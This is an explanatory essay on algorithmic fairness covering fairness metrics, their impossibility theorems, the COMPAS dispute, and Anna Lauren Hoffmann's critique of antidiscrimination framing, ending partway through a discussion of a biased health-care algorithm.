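# Hoffmann's critique of algorithmic fairness and the case for a broader view of disadvantage

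## What do fairness metrics measure?

Algorithmic fairness is the field that studies how automated decisions treat different social groups, and how to build systems that do not discriminate. Most of its researchers are computer scientists, though lawyers and philosophers have also contributed a great deal. Its main tool is the fairness metric, a statistical condition, usually an equality between groups, that researchers test an algorithm's decisions or scores against. The field grew quickly after 2016, when journalists and a software company publicly disagreed about a risk score used in a Florida county's courts. *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), mentions thousands of related papers from the last five years in which it was being written.

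In *Where fairness fails* (2019), the information scholar Anna Lauren Hoffmann argued that research on algorithmic fairness had inherited the weaknesses of US antidiscrimination thinking, which focuses on specific culprits, treats disadvantage one category at a time, and counts only lost rights, opportunities and resources. Judging this criticism requires some knowledge of what the metrics compute. They differ more than the word "fairness" suggests, and most of them conflict with one another.

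### From a score to a decision

A predictive decision system starts from records of past cases. For each person, the records include some features (income, prior arrests, exam results) and an outcome the institution cares about, such as whether the person repaid a loan. A learning algorithm finds patterns that connect the features to the outcome and applies them to a new person whose outcome nobody knows yet, usually to produce a score. In the loan example, the score would ideally be the share of people with the same features who repaid.

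An institution turns a score into a decision by picking a threshold and treating people above it differently from people below it. The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If wrongly saying yes and wrongly saying no are equally bad, it is a probability of one half. In lending, the two mistakes are not equally bad. Barocas and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that a lender loses six times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one. Lending is then profitable only when the chance of repayment is above six in seven, or about 86%. Raising the threshold turns away more people who would have repaid, while lowering it accepts more who will not.

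Any yes-or-no prediction has four possible results. A true positive is a person for whom the system correctly predicted that the outcome would occur, and a false positive is a person for whom it predicted this incorrectly. True and false negatives are people for whom it predicted, correctly or incorrectly, that the outcome would not occur. "Positive" means only that the system predicted the outcome, whether that outcome is good or bad. In lending, the outcome is usually repayment, so a false positive is someone who got a loan and defaulted. In criminal justice, it is a new arrest, so a false positive is someone whom the court treated as dangerous but who was not arrested again.

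The outcome in these definitions is always a recorded one, because institutions predict what they have data on. Barocas and colleagues give the standard example of arrests, which police departments use as a proxy for crime even though many crimes never lead to an arrest and officers choose whom to arrest.

Deleting race or sex from the data, the obvious safeguard, does little to prevent discrimination. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) attribute this to "redundant encodings", other features from which an algorithm can infer a protected attribute. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which law or ethics forbids unjustified differences in treatment. Visits to one website may correlate only slightly with being female, but an algorithm can make a good guess from a whole browsing history. Researchers therefore began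 examining an algorithm's decisions instead of its inputs.

### Four metrics

In the formulas, A is the group a person belongs to, R is the score, Ŷ is the decision (1 if favourable), and Y is the true outcome (1 if the person turns out to merit the favourable decision). P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the share of people in group a who receive the favourable decision.

Demographic parity holds when that share is the same in every group:

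P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

The formula for demographic parity does not include the true outcome Y. Anyone who believes that groups have an equal claim to some good, or who distrusts the records from which Y comes, has a reason to leave it out. Hardt and colleagues think the omission is a serious flaw, because a lender could choose borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in another and still pass, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. This can happen without malice, since a system with little data on a group will choose badly within it. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor wherever groups differ in how often they repay, because a lender who approved exactly the people who would repay would approve the groups at different rates. That objection depends on how good the records are, though, and if past injustice explains why one group repays less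 often, perfect prediction perpetuates the injustice.

Their own proposal brings Y back in. Equal opportunity holds when people who merit the favourable decision receive it at the same rate in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

Equal opportunity requires that, among people who would repay, the same share in each group gets a loan. Equalized odds also requires this among people who would not repay (Y = 0), so that both true positive rates and false positive rates are equal across groups. A perfect predictor satisfies both criteria. A lender can often adjust an imperfect one to satisfy either criterion without retraining it, by setting a different threshold for each group and, for equalized odds, sometimes deciding borderline cases at random. Hardt and colleagues also argue that the criteria give lenders a reason to collect better data, because a lender whose model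 works poorly for a minority can no longer leave that minority to bear the errors.

Calibration runs the other way, from the prediction to the outcome. It holds when a given score implies the same probability of the outcome in every group:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b), for every score r

For a yes-or-no prediction, the counterpart of calibration is predictive parity, or equal positive predictive value, meaning that positive predictions come true equally often in each group. A calibrated score can still fail to satisfy predictive parity at a given threshold if the groups' scores are distributed differently above that threshold.

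Calibration is intuitively appealing because a decision-maker who reads a score of 7 wants it to mean the same thing for everybody. Ordinary training also tends to produce it, at least roughly, when the features reveal group membership. In *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of the same textbook, Barocas and colleagues call calibration a sanity check and show how little it can guarantee. A lender could assess one group's members very accurately, give every member of another group that group's average score, and still satisfy calibration.

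The choice of metric matters in practice. Barocas and colleagues tested several lending rules using 2003 US Federal Reserve data on the credit scores and later payment records of 174,047 people. With thresholds that maximised the lender's profit, among borrowers who would repay, Asian borrowers received loans at twice the rate of Black borrowers. With thresholds that equalised approval rates, among borrowers who would default, Black borrowers received loans at more than three times the rate of Asian borrowers. A loan that ends in default is a doubtful benefit to the borrower, so the second rule had drawbacks for the people it might seem to favour.

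### Why the metrics conflict

A hypothetical bank has 1,000 loan applicants from each of two groups. Half of the applicants in Group 1 would repay a loan, compared with a fifth in Group 2. These shares are the groups' base rates. In both groups, the bank's system approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 200 |
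| Would not repay | 500 | 800 |
| Approved, would repay | 400 | 160 |
| Approved, would not repay | 100 | 160 |
| All approved | 500 (50%) | 320 (32%) |
| Approved applicants who repay | 80% | 50% |

The system satisfies equalized odds exactly. It fails demographic parity because it approves 50% of Group 1 and 32% of Group 2. It also fails predictive parity, since 80% of approved applicants in Group 1 repay, compared with 50% in Group 2. Nobody biased the system against either group. A larger share of Group 2 will not repay, so the same 20% error rate wrongly approves more of them, alongside fewer good borrowers.

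Suppose the bank tries to fix this. If it wants 80% of its Group 2 approvals to be correct while still approving the same 160 good borrowers, it can approve only 40 bad ones. That cuts the group's false positive rate from 20% to 5%, which breaks equalized odds. If it instead wants to approve half of Group 2, it must approve 500 people, of whom at most 200 will repay.

The pattern is general. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation behind it. With p for a group's base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates:

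FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

With a positive predictive value of 80% and a false negative rate of 20%, the false positive rate is 20% when the base rate is one half and 5% when it is one fifth. If two groups have different base rates but the same positive predictive value, a useful instrument can give them the same false positive and false negative rates only if it makes no false positive errors.

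Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for scores. They require strict calibration, so that in each group, for example, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 have the outcome. They also require both groups to have the same average score among people who have the outcome, and the same average score among people who do not. All three conditions can hold together only if the system predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

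Within a group, let s₁ be the average score of people with the outcome and s₀ the average score of people without it. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal its base rate, p, so p = p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₀, which rearranges to s₀ = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − s₁). Two groups with different base rates therefore cannot have the same s₁ and s₀ unless prediction is perfect, with s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0.

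Kleinberg and colleagues show that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the groups' base rates are close to equal. The same limit applies however the scores are produced, including by a panel of human judges. When base rates differ, demographic parity is incompatible with calibration. It is also incompatible with equalized odds if the outcome is yes-or-no and the score has any predictive value. As Barocas and colleagues point out, researchers on educational testing reached similar conclusions in the 1960s and 1970s, and computer scientists later rediscovered their work.

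### The COMPAS dispute

The theorems appeared during a dispute over COMPAS, a risk assessment tool made by Northpointe, since renamed Equivant. The tool scores defendants from 1 to 10 using more than 100 factors, according to *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), and judges see such scores when they decide whether to detain someone before trial. On 23 May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation by Angwin, Larson and colleagues, whose headline called the software "biased against blacks".

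ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the algorithm's error rates for black and white defendants. The reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, kept those assessed before trial, and matched them to later criminal records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and any score above 4 as a prediction of it. Among people who were not rearrested, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had scored above 4. Among people who were rearrested, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had scored 4 or below.

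Northpointe, now Equivant, replied in its *Response to ProPublica* that the reporters had used the wrong statistics and ignored the different base rates of the two groups. COMPAS did well on the company's test. By ProPublica's own count, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, 2016) also defended COMPAS and accused ProPublica of faulty statistics. Northpointe dismissed the error rates as of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". That remark has a real argument behind it, because a judge with a score in hand does not know who will reoffend and can only ask what the score implies. ProPublica reviewed the company's claims and stood by its findings.

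*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022) clearly sets out the definition of fairness each side used. ProPublica relied on equalized odds, which requires that people who behave the same way be treated the same way, so a black defendant who does not reoffend should be no more likely to get a high-risk score than a white defendant who does not. Northpointe and its defenders relied on calibration, which requires that people who are equally likely to reoffend be treated the same way, so a given score should mean the same thing whatever the defendant's race. In the Broward data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and with base rates that far apart the tool could not have satisfied both definitions.

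Critics thought a cut-off of 4 was too low, but Chouldechova found large gaps in error rates at a cut-off of 7 too. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found an important error in how ProPublica had built its two-year files. The exact percentages therefore warrant some caution, but the mathematical conflict does not depend on them.

Philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about whether the gap in false positives shows that COMPAS was unfair. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, and objects that the term "trade-off" assumes both sides are worth having. Barocas and colleagues admit that equal error rates are the hardest of the metrics to tie to a moral principle, but think they undeniably touch on a common intuition about fairness.

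Chouldechova looks instead at how risk ratings affect people. If a high-risk rating added twelve months to a sentence, then with ProPublica's error rates, black defendants who would never have reoffended would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who would never have reoffended. Predictive parity does not prevent this. Both camps also relied on arrest records, so if police arrest black residents more readily for the same conduct, the base rates that were supposed to settle the argument are in doubt.

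### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US antidiscrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, whether the decision-maker relies on it openly or deliberately uses a proxy. Disparate impact means that a formally neutral rule falls more heavily on a protected group without adequate justification. A rough test for disparate impact is the four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most favoured group's. The bank above would fail, since Group 2's approval rate of 32% is only 64% of Group 1's 50%. Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out* applies the same distinction to fairness metrics, linking rules about a system's inputs to disparate treatment and comparisons of its outputs, including all four metrics above, to disparate impact. The two doctrines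 can conflict. A bank that lowered the threshold for Group 2 alone would reduce the disparity in approvals by taking group membership into account, which looks like disparate treatment. Green expects US law to bar most attempts to sacrifice calibration for another metric.

### What every metric counts as disadvantage

Although the metrics conflict, an auditor can compute any of them from the same three pieces of information about each person: their group, the system's prediction, and the recorded outcome. If each of these has only two possible values, eight counts are enough to compute every metric, one for each combination of values. Hardt and colleagues call such tests "oblivious" and consider it an advantage that nobody needs to see inside the system.

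Very different situations can produce the same fairness metrics. Barocas and colleagues note that a gap in acceptance rates may come from a spiteful manager or from an unequal school system, and that an auditor cannot tell which from the numbers alone. The metrics also leave out people who never reach the decision. In *Relative notions of fairness*, Barocas and colleagues imagine that half of one group's loan applicants, chosen at random, give up on applying. Every metric stays the same, although nobody would call a bank fair if it had discouraged them. Green objects more broadly that the usual methods confine the analysis to isolated decision points.

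The metrics therefore share a narrow idea of disadvantage. They measure it as a gap between predefined groups in one outcome of one decision. The gap may be in how often people are approved, how often the system misjudges them, or what their scores imply. If there is no gap, the metrics show no disadvantage, even when the decision harms members of every group equally.

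## What does Hoffmann argue?

Hoffmann (2019), in *Where fairness fails*, traces this narrow idea of disadvantage to what she calls antidiscrimination discourse, the legal and liberal political language of rights, due process and non-discrimination. Her paper is a short conceptual essay with no original data or experiments. She barely addresses the conflict between metrics, and her critique would apply even if one system could satisfy them all. She never discusses calibration, and she cites Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem only in a list.

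### The argument in steps

Hoffmann does not number her premises, but her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. US antidiscrimination law has well-documented limits. It tends to look for a culprit, to consider one category such as race or sex at a time, and to count only certain kinds of loss. These habits prevent it from changing the social hierarchy behind discrimination.
2. Research on fair algorithms has the same habits.
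3. The habits have the same effect in computing as in law.
4. Research on fair algorithms will therefore also fail to change the hierarchy.

Hoffmann leaves step 3 unstated, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

She uses "hierarchy" to mean the social processes that make some people advantaged and others disadvantaged before any algorithm assesses them. If the bank in the earlier example equalised its approval rates, more people in Group 2 would get loans, but whatever had made them less able to repay, such as low wages or a lack of family savings, would remain.

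Hoffmann calls the search for a culprit the "bad actor" frame. She takes the idea from the legal scholar Alan Freeman, who argued in 1978 that US courts had reduced discrimination to the misconduct of particular people. In her view, researchers do something similar when they trace an unfair result to a biased designer, a flawed data set or a faulty model, and treat wider social causes as outside their responsibility.

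Hoffmann uses the term "single-axis thinking" for analysing discrimination one category at a time. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw showed that this approach left Black women unprotected in employment cases. Hoffmann adds that courts and computer scientists focus on who is worse off and rarely ask how institutions produce advantages for everyone else.

The remaining limit is that antidiscrimination discourse deals mainly with losses of rights, opportunities and resources. Hoffmann draws on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, among others, to argue that this leaves out injuries to dignity and the power of institutions to decide what kind of person counts as normal.

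The evidence for step 2 is selective. Hoffmann examines a handful of computing papers and adds what she calls a "cursory survey" of the topics researchers had taken up. She also grants that many writers already accepted that algorithms can discriminate without anyone intending it. The journal accepted her paper in January 2019, when the field was a few years into its rapid growth, so step 2 may have been true then but may be less true now.

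### The earlier research

Concern about discrimination by computer is older than the COMPAS dispute. Hoffmann begins with the 1950s and 1960s, when the US government started to computerise its records. Congressional hearings then exposed unreliable data collection by credit and medical reporting agencies, and Congress later passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published an influential account of computer systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate". Their opening example was airline reservation software that favoured one airline over its competitors. Hoffmann credits them with connecting computing to discrimination in general, though not to the history of any particular group.

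The communication scholar Oscar Gandy had been writing about the same problem since the early 1990s. Gandy (2011), in *Consumer Protection in Cyberspace*, calls profiling systems "discriminatory technologies" because discrimination "is what they are designed to do". Companies use them to sort people by how much they are likely to be worth. Gandy sets malicious intent aside and focuses on what he calls cumulative disadvantage, in which repeated sorting adds to the disadvantages that people already face because of race, class or gender. For example, a low credit score might raise the price of a loan, and the higher payments might then make it harder to qualify for a flat. He also worries about groups that exist only in a company's statistical analysis, since their members seldom organise to defend their interests.

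Much of Hoffmann's case against looking for culprits is therefore already in Gandy's work, but she differs from him over where to look for ideas. In 2010 Gandy concluded that research on privacy and surveillance was inadequate for dealing with systems whose purpose is to discriminate, and he suggested the history and literature of civil rights law as another source of ideas. Hoffmann replies that antidiscrimination law has serious limits of its own.

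Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, had already found some of them. They studied how Title VII, the federal ban on employment discrimination, would apply to data mining. An employer can defend a practice that has a disparate impact by showing that it predicts how people will do in the job. Data mining is a way of finding such predictors, so it would seem to be legal even when the patterns it finds reflect past prejudice. Barocas and Selbst concluded that the problem required a "wholesale reexamination" of what discrimination and fairness mean. Hoffmann calls their paper influential, which complicates her story a little, because researchers who learned their legal categories from it were also warned that those categories were inadequate.

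Barocas and Selbst also describe a tension between two theories of what antidiscrimination law is for. Anticlassification is the view that decision-makers should not sort people by protected attributes. Antisubordination is the view that the law should end the inferior position of certain groups, which is close to what Hoffmann wants. Her criticism of the law therefore fits how US courts have applied it better than it fits antidiscrimination thought as a whole. Her wording often allows for this, as when she blames the way courts have "interpreted ideals like fairness and antidiscrimination".

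### Does the comparison with law hold?

Hoffmann reasons by analogy from law to computing, which works only if whatever made the law fail is also at work in computing. A resemblance between the two is not enough. Courts and auditors both compare groups, for instance, but a court does so because a plaintiff has to prove a case, and an auditor does so because the comparison is easy to compute. Perhaps antidiscrimination law achieved less than its supporters hoped because victims could not afford to sue, or because judges read the statutes narrowly. Neither problem would carry over to computing just because computer scientists use the same vocabulary.

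Fairness researchers did borrow the vocabulary of antidiscrimination law. Hardt and colleagues open their paper with the growing use of machine learning in areas that this law protects, and they quote a White House report that called for "equal opportunity by design". They also cite an earlier formal test based on the four-fifths rule. But the metrics are not simply copies of legal doctrine, since equalized odds can require separate thresholds for different groups, which may count as disparate treatment.

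The analogy is most convincing for single-axis thinking. A court that considers race and sex separately can miss a harm that falls only on Black women, and so can an auditor who computes a metric by race and then by sex.

The argument is less convincing about the search for a culprit. A plaintiff who cannot identify one may lose in court, but a gap in approval rates violates demographic parity no matter who caused it. Law and computing also seem to have arrived at the narrow list of goods separately. Antidiscrimination law developed around areas such as voting, housing and employment, while auditors work with whatever outcomes institutions record.

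Hoffmann's conclusion may be true even if the analogy fails. In places she argues directly, without relying on the law, that fairness metrics do not address social hierarchy. For example, she argues against Hardt and colleagues that equal error rates can hide unequal consequences, because a better-off person is more likely to have the time or money to contest a wrong decision.

The bank example shows how this could happen. The bank wrongly refuses 100 of the 500 good borrowers in Group 1 and 40 of the 200 in Group 2, which is 20% of each. Suppose half of the wrongly refused borrowers in Group 1 get the decision reversed, but only a tenth of those in Group 2 do. The share of good borrowers left without a loan is then 10% in Group 1 and 18% in Group 2, although the algorithm's own error rates are still equal.

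A defender of metrics could fairly reply that computing error rates after appeals instead of before would reveal the gap. But those rates would still not show why one group has more time and money for appeals, which is the question Hoffmann cares about most.

### A slip over "equal opportunity"

Hoffmann makes one technical mistake, in her summary of fairness definitions. She writes that the "equal opportunity constraint" seeks parity in both false positive and false negative rates, but Hardt and colleagues call that condition equalized odds. Their equal opportunity metric requires parity only in false negative rates. Later in the paper, Hoffmann correctly describes parity in both error rates as their conception of "non-discrimination".

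The difference matters when choosing a metric, because a lender could satisfy equal opportunity while approving a much larger share of the people who will default in one group than in the other.

The mistake does not undermine Hoffmann's argument, however. Equal opportunity is a weaker requirement than equalized odds, because every system that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies equal opportunity. So if equalized odds does too little about hierarchy, equal opportunity does too little as well.

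### The limits she sets and the research she proposes

Hoffmann restricts her discussion to the United States and uses American legal history to explain the weaknesses of formulas such as equalized odds. These formulas are the same everywhere, but applying her argument to a country with different equality law would require examining how that law has worked. Even for the United States, she calls the degree of equality law's success "an open and ongoing question".

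She also states her conclusion more cautiously in some places than in others. In the abstract, she writes that efforts to achieve fairness "fail to address" the hierarchy. By the end of the paper, she predicts only that work "too firmly rooted" in antidiscrimination discourse "will likely fail" to do so. The later claim is easier to defend because it leaves room for technical work with broader aims. Similarly, she calls the limits of antidiscrimination discourse "perhaps fatal" for achieving social justice, but denies offering "some fatal diagnosis" of research on data and discrimination. She wants the limits to be a starting point for further work. She also accepts that attention to rights, opportunities and resources can help oppressed people and may be part of future solutions.

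Her proposals for that work correspond loosely to the three limits:

- Researchers should study the institutions and social orders that algorithmic systems help to create, including the habit of reducing people to data and optimising over them. In lending, this might mean asking how credit scores came to affect so much of a person's life, as well as whether the scores are accurate.
- They should study how systematic advantage arises and comes to seem normal. A study of lending might ask whose working lives and family finances a bank treats as the standard for a good borrower.
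- They should stop assuming that algorithms only inform or make decisions about who gets what. Algorithms also shape the ideas and social conditions behind such decisions. A credit score, for example, may influence what people think a responsible adult is.

These are subjects for research, but Hoffmann offers no method for studying them. She gives no test of whether a system has weakened a hierarchy, and she warns that there is no easy "fix" in the code or training data. She gives computer scientists much more guidance on what to read than on how to build systems.

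### How critics took up the paper

Weinberg (2022), in *Rethinking Fairness*, reviewed 58 works published between 2015 and 2021, from fields including philosophy, law, anthropology and feminist studies. She summarises Hoffmann's three limits as part of the field's history, then sorts criticism of technical approaches to fairness into nine themes. Some are close to Hoffmann's concerns, such as how researchers define fairness, how they use racial categories, and how little attention they pay to long-term effects. Others go well beyond her paper, such as companies' use of fairness measures to avoid regulation, the collection of data without consent, and the lack of any democratic say in how systems are designed.

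Weinberg also writes that many fairness benchmarks take their terms directly from US antidiscrimination law, but she cites Hoffmann for this, so it is not independent support. Her survey is good evidence that critics in many disciplines share Hoffmann's worries. But it covers only works that present themselves as critiques, and it was not designed to show how well computer scientists have answered them.

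By 2026 some technical researchers were treating the general point as settled. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), which evaluates ways to adjust early warning systems controlled by outside vendors, cites "extensive scholarship" showing that statistical methods are insufficient against structural injustice. Structural injustice is unjust disadvantage that social arrangements as a whole produce and that nobody can trace to one wrongdoer. The paper still uses fairness metrics, but says it cannot reveal structural injustice with them.

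People who accept the criticism disagree about how to respond. Tang, London and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, want better measurement, including measurement of the social conditions that shape people's attributes and outcomes. Davis and Williams, in *The Injustice of Fairness*, would replace fairness as the goal with "algorithmic reparation", which centres on repair and redress.

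*Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), an article in the *Florida State University Law Review*, takes a more favorable view of existing law than Hoffmann does. It argues that current discrimination law already answers most of the fairness claims that automated decisions are likely to raise. This only partly contradicts Hoffmann, because many of the injustices she describes would never become legal claims.

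Hoffmann's criticism later became harsher. Her main charge in 2019 was that well-meant work failed to address social hierarchy. In *Terms of Inclusion*, she turns from fairness to the popular language of inclusion in data ethics, and argues that it helps to "scatter opposition to structural inequality" and to keep social hierarchy in place.

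## Is it enough to find and repair the biased part of a system?

Hoffmann's objection to searching for the biased part of a system comes from legal scholarship of the 1970s. In *Legitimizing Racial Discrimination Through Antidiscrimination Law*, Freeman (1978) asked why racial inequality in the United States had outlasted the laws against discrimination. He reviewed twenty-five years of Supreme Court decisions, as Barnes (2016) recounts in *The More Things Change*, and concluded that the Court had defined discrimination too narrowly. Hoffmann makes the same complaint about engineers who repair one part of a system.

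### Freeman on fault and causation

Freeman describes two perspectives on racial discrimination. From the victim's perspective, discrimination is a condition that includes a lack of jobs, money and housing, and the experience of always being seen as a member of a group. It lasts as long as those circumstances do. From the perpetrator's perspective, discrimination is something that particular people do to others, and it ends once a court has stopped them and undone the specific effects of their actions. Freeman argues that US courts adopted the perpetrator's perspective, which left the law "ultimately indifferent to the condition of the victim".

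School segregation is one of Freeman's main examples. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court ruled against states that separated black and white pupils. He argues that, from the victim's perspective, the ruling should have given black children a right to integrated classrooms or to equally well-funded schools. By 1978 they had only a right to attend schools that local authorities had not segregated on purpose. Pupils had no claim if their school was all black because of where families lived and no official had intended it.

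Freeman traces this result to two requirements, which he calls fault and causation. Fault means that only intentional discrimination counts, so an official can escape responsibility by showing that a decision had a good reason, or no reason at all. This requirement also lets people who have not intentionally discriminated think of themselves as innocent, and they resent sharing the burden of a remedy. Freeman thinks this resentment explains much of the anger about "reverse discrimination".

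The causation requirement means that victims must isolate the harms an identifiable wrongdoer caused, even if winning would make no difference to them unless other conditions also changed. A woman might prove that an employer rejected her because of her race and still be unable to take the job because no bus runs from her neighbourhood. Any harm she cannot link to a wrongdoer looks like an accident, or like the work of what Freeman calls "ancestral demons", earlier wrongdoers whose responsibility nobody inherits.

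The perpetrator perspective therefore excludes most of the harm caused by neutral rules, past injustice and poverty. Freeman adds that people who hold it assume discrimination is only the misconduct of a few. On that view, competition would distribute jobs and houses fairly without those few, and any remaining racial gap would reflect a lack of merit. He lists "objective selection systems" among the things such people do not question, and credit scores and risk scores fit that description well.

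### From bad actors to bad data

Some accounts of algorithmic bias focus on bad actors, attributing the bias to designers' blind spots or the make-up of engineering teams. Hoffmann objects that this reduces a system's failings to the prejudices of the people who built it.

Some accounts don't blame people. Barocas and Selbst, for example, describe two ways data mining can discriminate. It can go "wrong" because the data contain errors, or it can go "right" and accurately reproduce existing prejudice. A lender's system goes wrong if clerical mistakes make one group's repayment history look worse than it was. It goes right, and still discriminates, if the records are correct but members of the group repaid less often because employers had refused them well-paid jobs.

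Hoffmann replies that researchers can stop blaming people and still look for a single source of the problem. They replace "bad actors" with "bad data" or "bad algorithms". She points to the common phrase that biases "sneak in" to a system, which implies that the system is otherwise sound. Engineers set aside whatever they cannot trace to a part of the system as somebody else's problem or an unchangeable fact of history.

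Of the two parts of Freeman's analysis, fault and causation, mainly causation carries over to computing. Engineers can correct a data set without blaming anyone, but they still have to change something in particular, and they usually choose something they control. The lender whose data mining goes right is the best example for Hoffmann's argument, because its records are accurate and its model works, so there is no defective part to find.

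Hoffmann extends the argument to implicit bias, meaning prejudiced associations that people are not aware of. She argues that technology companies treat this bias as something that infects people from outside, and that they expect "a few all-day seminars" to remove it. In her view, people cultivate and maintain bias through what they do every day. She compares implicit bias to Freeman's ancestral demons, which stretches his phrase, because his demons were past wrongdoers and hers are prejudices that possess people now. The comparison still has some force, since blaming either kind of demon excuses the people who benefit from present arrangements. She objects to how companies think about the training, but presents no evidence on whether it changes anyone's behaviour.

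Legal scholars had already tried to move beyond individual wrongdoers, an effort Samuel Bagenstos called "the structural turn" in a 2006 article. One version, Sturm's *Second generation employment discrimination*, concerns bias that arises from informal norms, networking, mentoring and evaluation. For example, senior men in a firm might mostly mentor younger men without anyone deciding to hold women back. Sturm wants the law to encourage employers to find and solve such problems themselves, and presents three case studies of how this might work.

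Bagenstos was more pessimistic. He argued that existing law's individualistic remedies were "no match" for these problems, and that courts could not make workplaces serve the law's purposes without some idea of what workplace equality should mean. Hoffmann cites him as evidence of the law's limits, but his argument also creates a difficulty for her, because anyone who looks beyond the faulty part of an algorithm needs a standard for judging the wider system, and she does not provide one.

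### What an abstract model leaves out

Some computer scientists reached a similar conclusion from inside the field. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) blame a habit that every programmer learns, describing a system only by its inputs and outputs. Two of the five researchers, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had earlier helped turn the four-fifths rule into a formal test for algorithms. The group argues that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as courts, and that calling a tool inside such a system fair is a category error. They list five "traps" that result, three of which help explain why a repair may fail.

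Engineers fall into the framing trap when they model only part of the system that is supposed to be fair. Selbst and colleagues use the example of judges, who do not consistently follow the recommendations that come with risk scores. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 70% of black defendants and 70% of white defendants before trial. Judges follow every recommendation to detain but overrule a fifth of the release recommendations for black defendants and a tenth of those for white defendants. Courts then release 56% of black defendants and 63% of white defendants, so their decisions violate demographic parity even though the tool satisfies it.

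People fall into the portability trap when they reuse a solution in a setting it does not suit. Programmers admire code that works anywhere, and some fairness researchers have tried to build a "fair wrapper" that would fit around any classifier. But every such method makes assumptions, such as that the recorded data are close to the truth, which might be reasonable for loan repayments but not for arrests. Even two courts may differ too much to share a tool. Selbst and colleagues compare this to a case studied by the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, in which French engineers designed generators and light bulbs that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villages would share a generator or how people would pay for the electricity.

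In the formalism trap, engineers treat a mathematical definition as the whole meaning of fairness. An employer breaks the law by firing someone because of her race, but not by firing her for poor work. The outcome is the same, so a metric that compares only outcomes cannot tell these cases apart. Selbst and colleagues add that people keep arguing about what fairness requires and changing their minds, so engineers who build one definition into software take a side in a political dispute.

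They are more hopeful than Hoffmann about engineering. They recommend that designers include at least one social element in the system they model, such as how judges respond to scores, and state the limits of any fairness guarantee. Wielinga, in *Complex Equality and Algorithmic Fairness*, suggests avoiding the traps by asking which goods a system distributes and how a community thinks people should share each one. A system that looks for benefit fraud, for instance, distributes suspicion and distress as well as money. Wielinga admits that this approach is better at detecting unfairness based on wealth or education than unfairness based on race or gender, because nobody distributes race or gender as goods.

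Some computer scientists do not accept that these questions are theirs to answer. In *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, Bian and You (2025) report that some people, especially those outside fairness research, told them in conversations and peer reviews that mathematical correctness matters far more than social considerations, and that the latter are not a computer scientist's job. The evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that the warning from Selbst and colleagues had not reached everyone six years later.

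The charge of a category error goes too far in one respect, because a tool can make the system around it less fair even if it is not fair or unfair on its own. Repairing such a tool should help.

### A repair that helped

The best-known example is a health algorithm that Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. US health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, to patients with complex needs. Because this help is expensive, the health systems use commercial algorithms to choose who gets it. By industry estimates, companies apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

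Outside researchers can rarely study a commercial algorithm in detail, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs and predictions of one, along with the patients' medical records. They studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile. It asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

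At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients the hospital would automatically select from 17.7% to 46.5%.

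The algorithm did not use race, but its target was the problem. It predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and the health system treated the prediction as a measure of need. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they received less care, so even accurate cost predictions would underestimate how ill they were.

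Two standard checks would have missed this bias. The scores were roughly calibrated for cost, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to have about the same healthcare costs. Judged by selection rates, the system would even have seemed to favour Black patients, who made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the cut-off. The bias became visible only when the researchers compared the scores with patients' health.

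They then trained three new algorithms in the same way, each with a different target, and looked at the patients each one placed above the 97th percentile.

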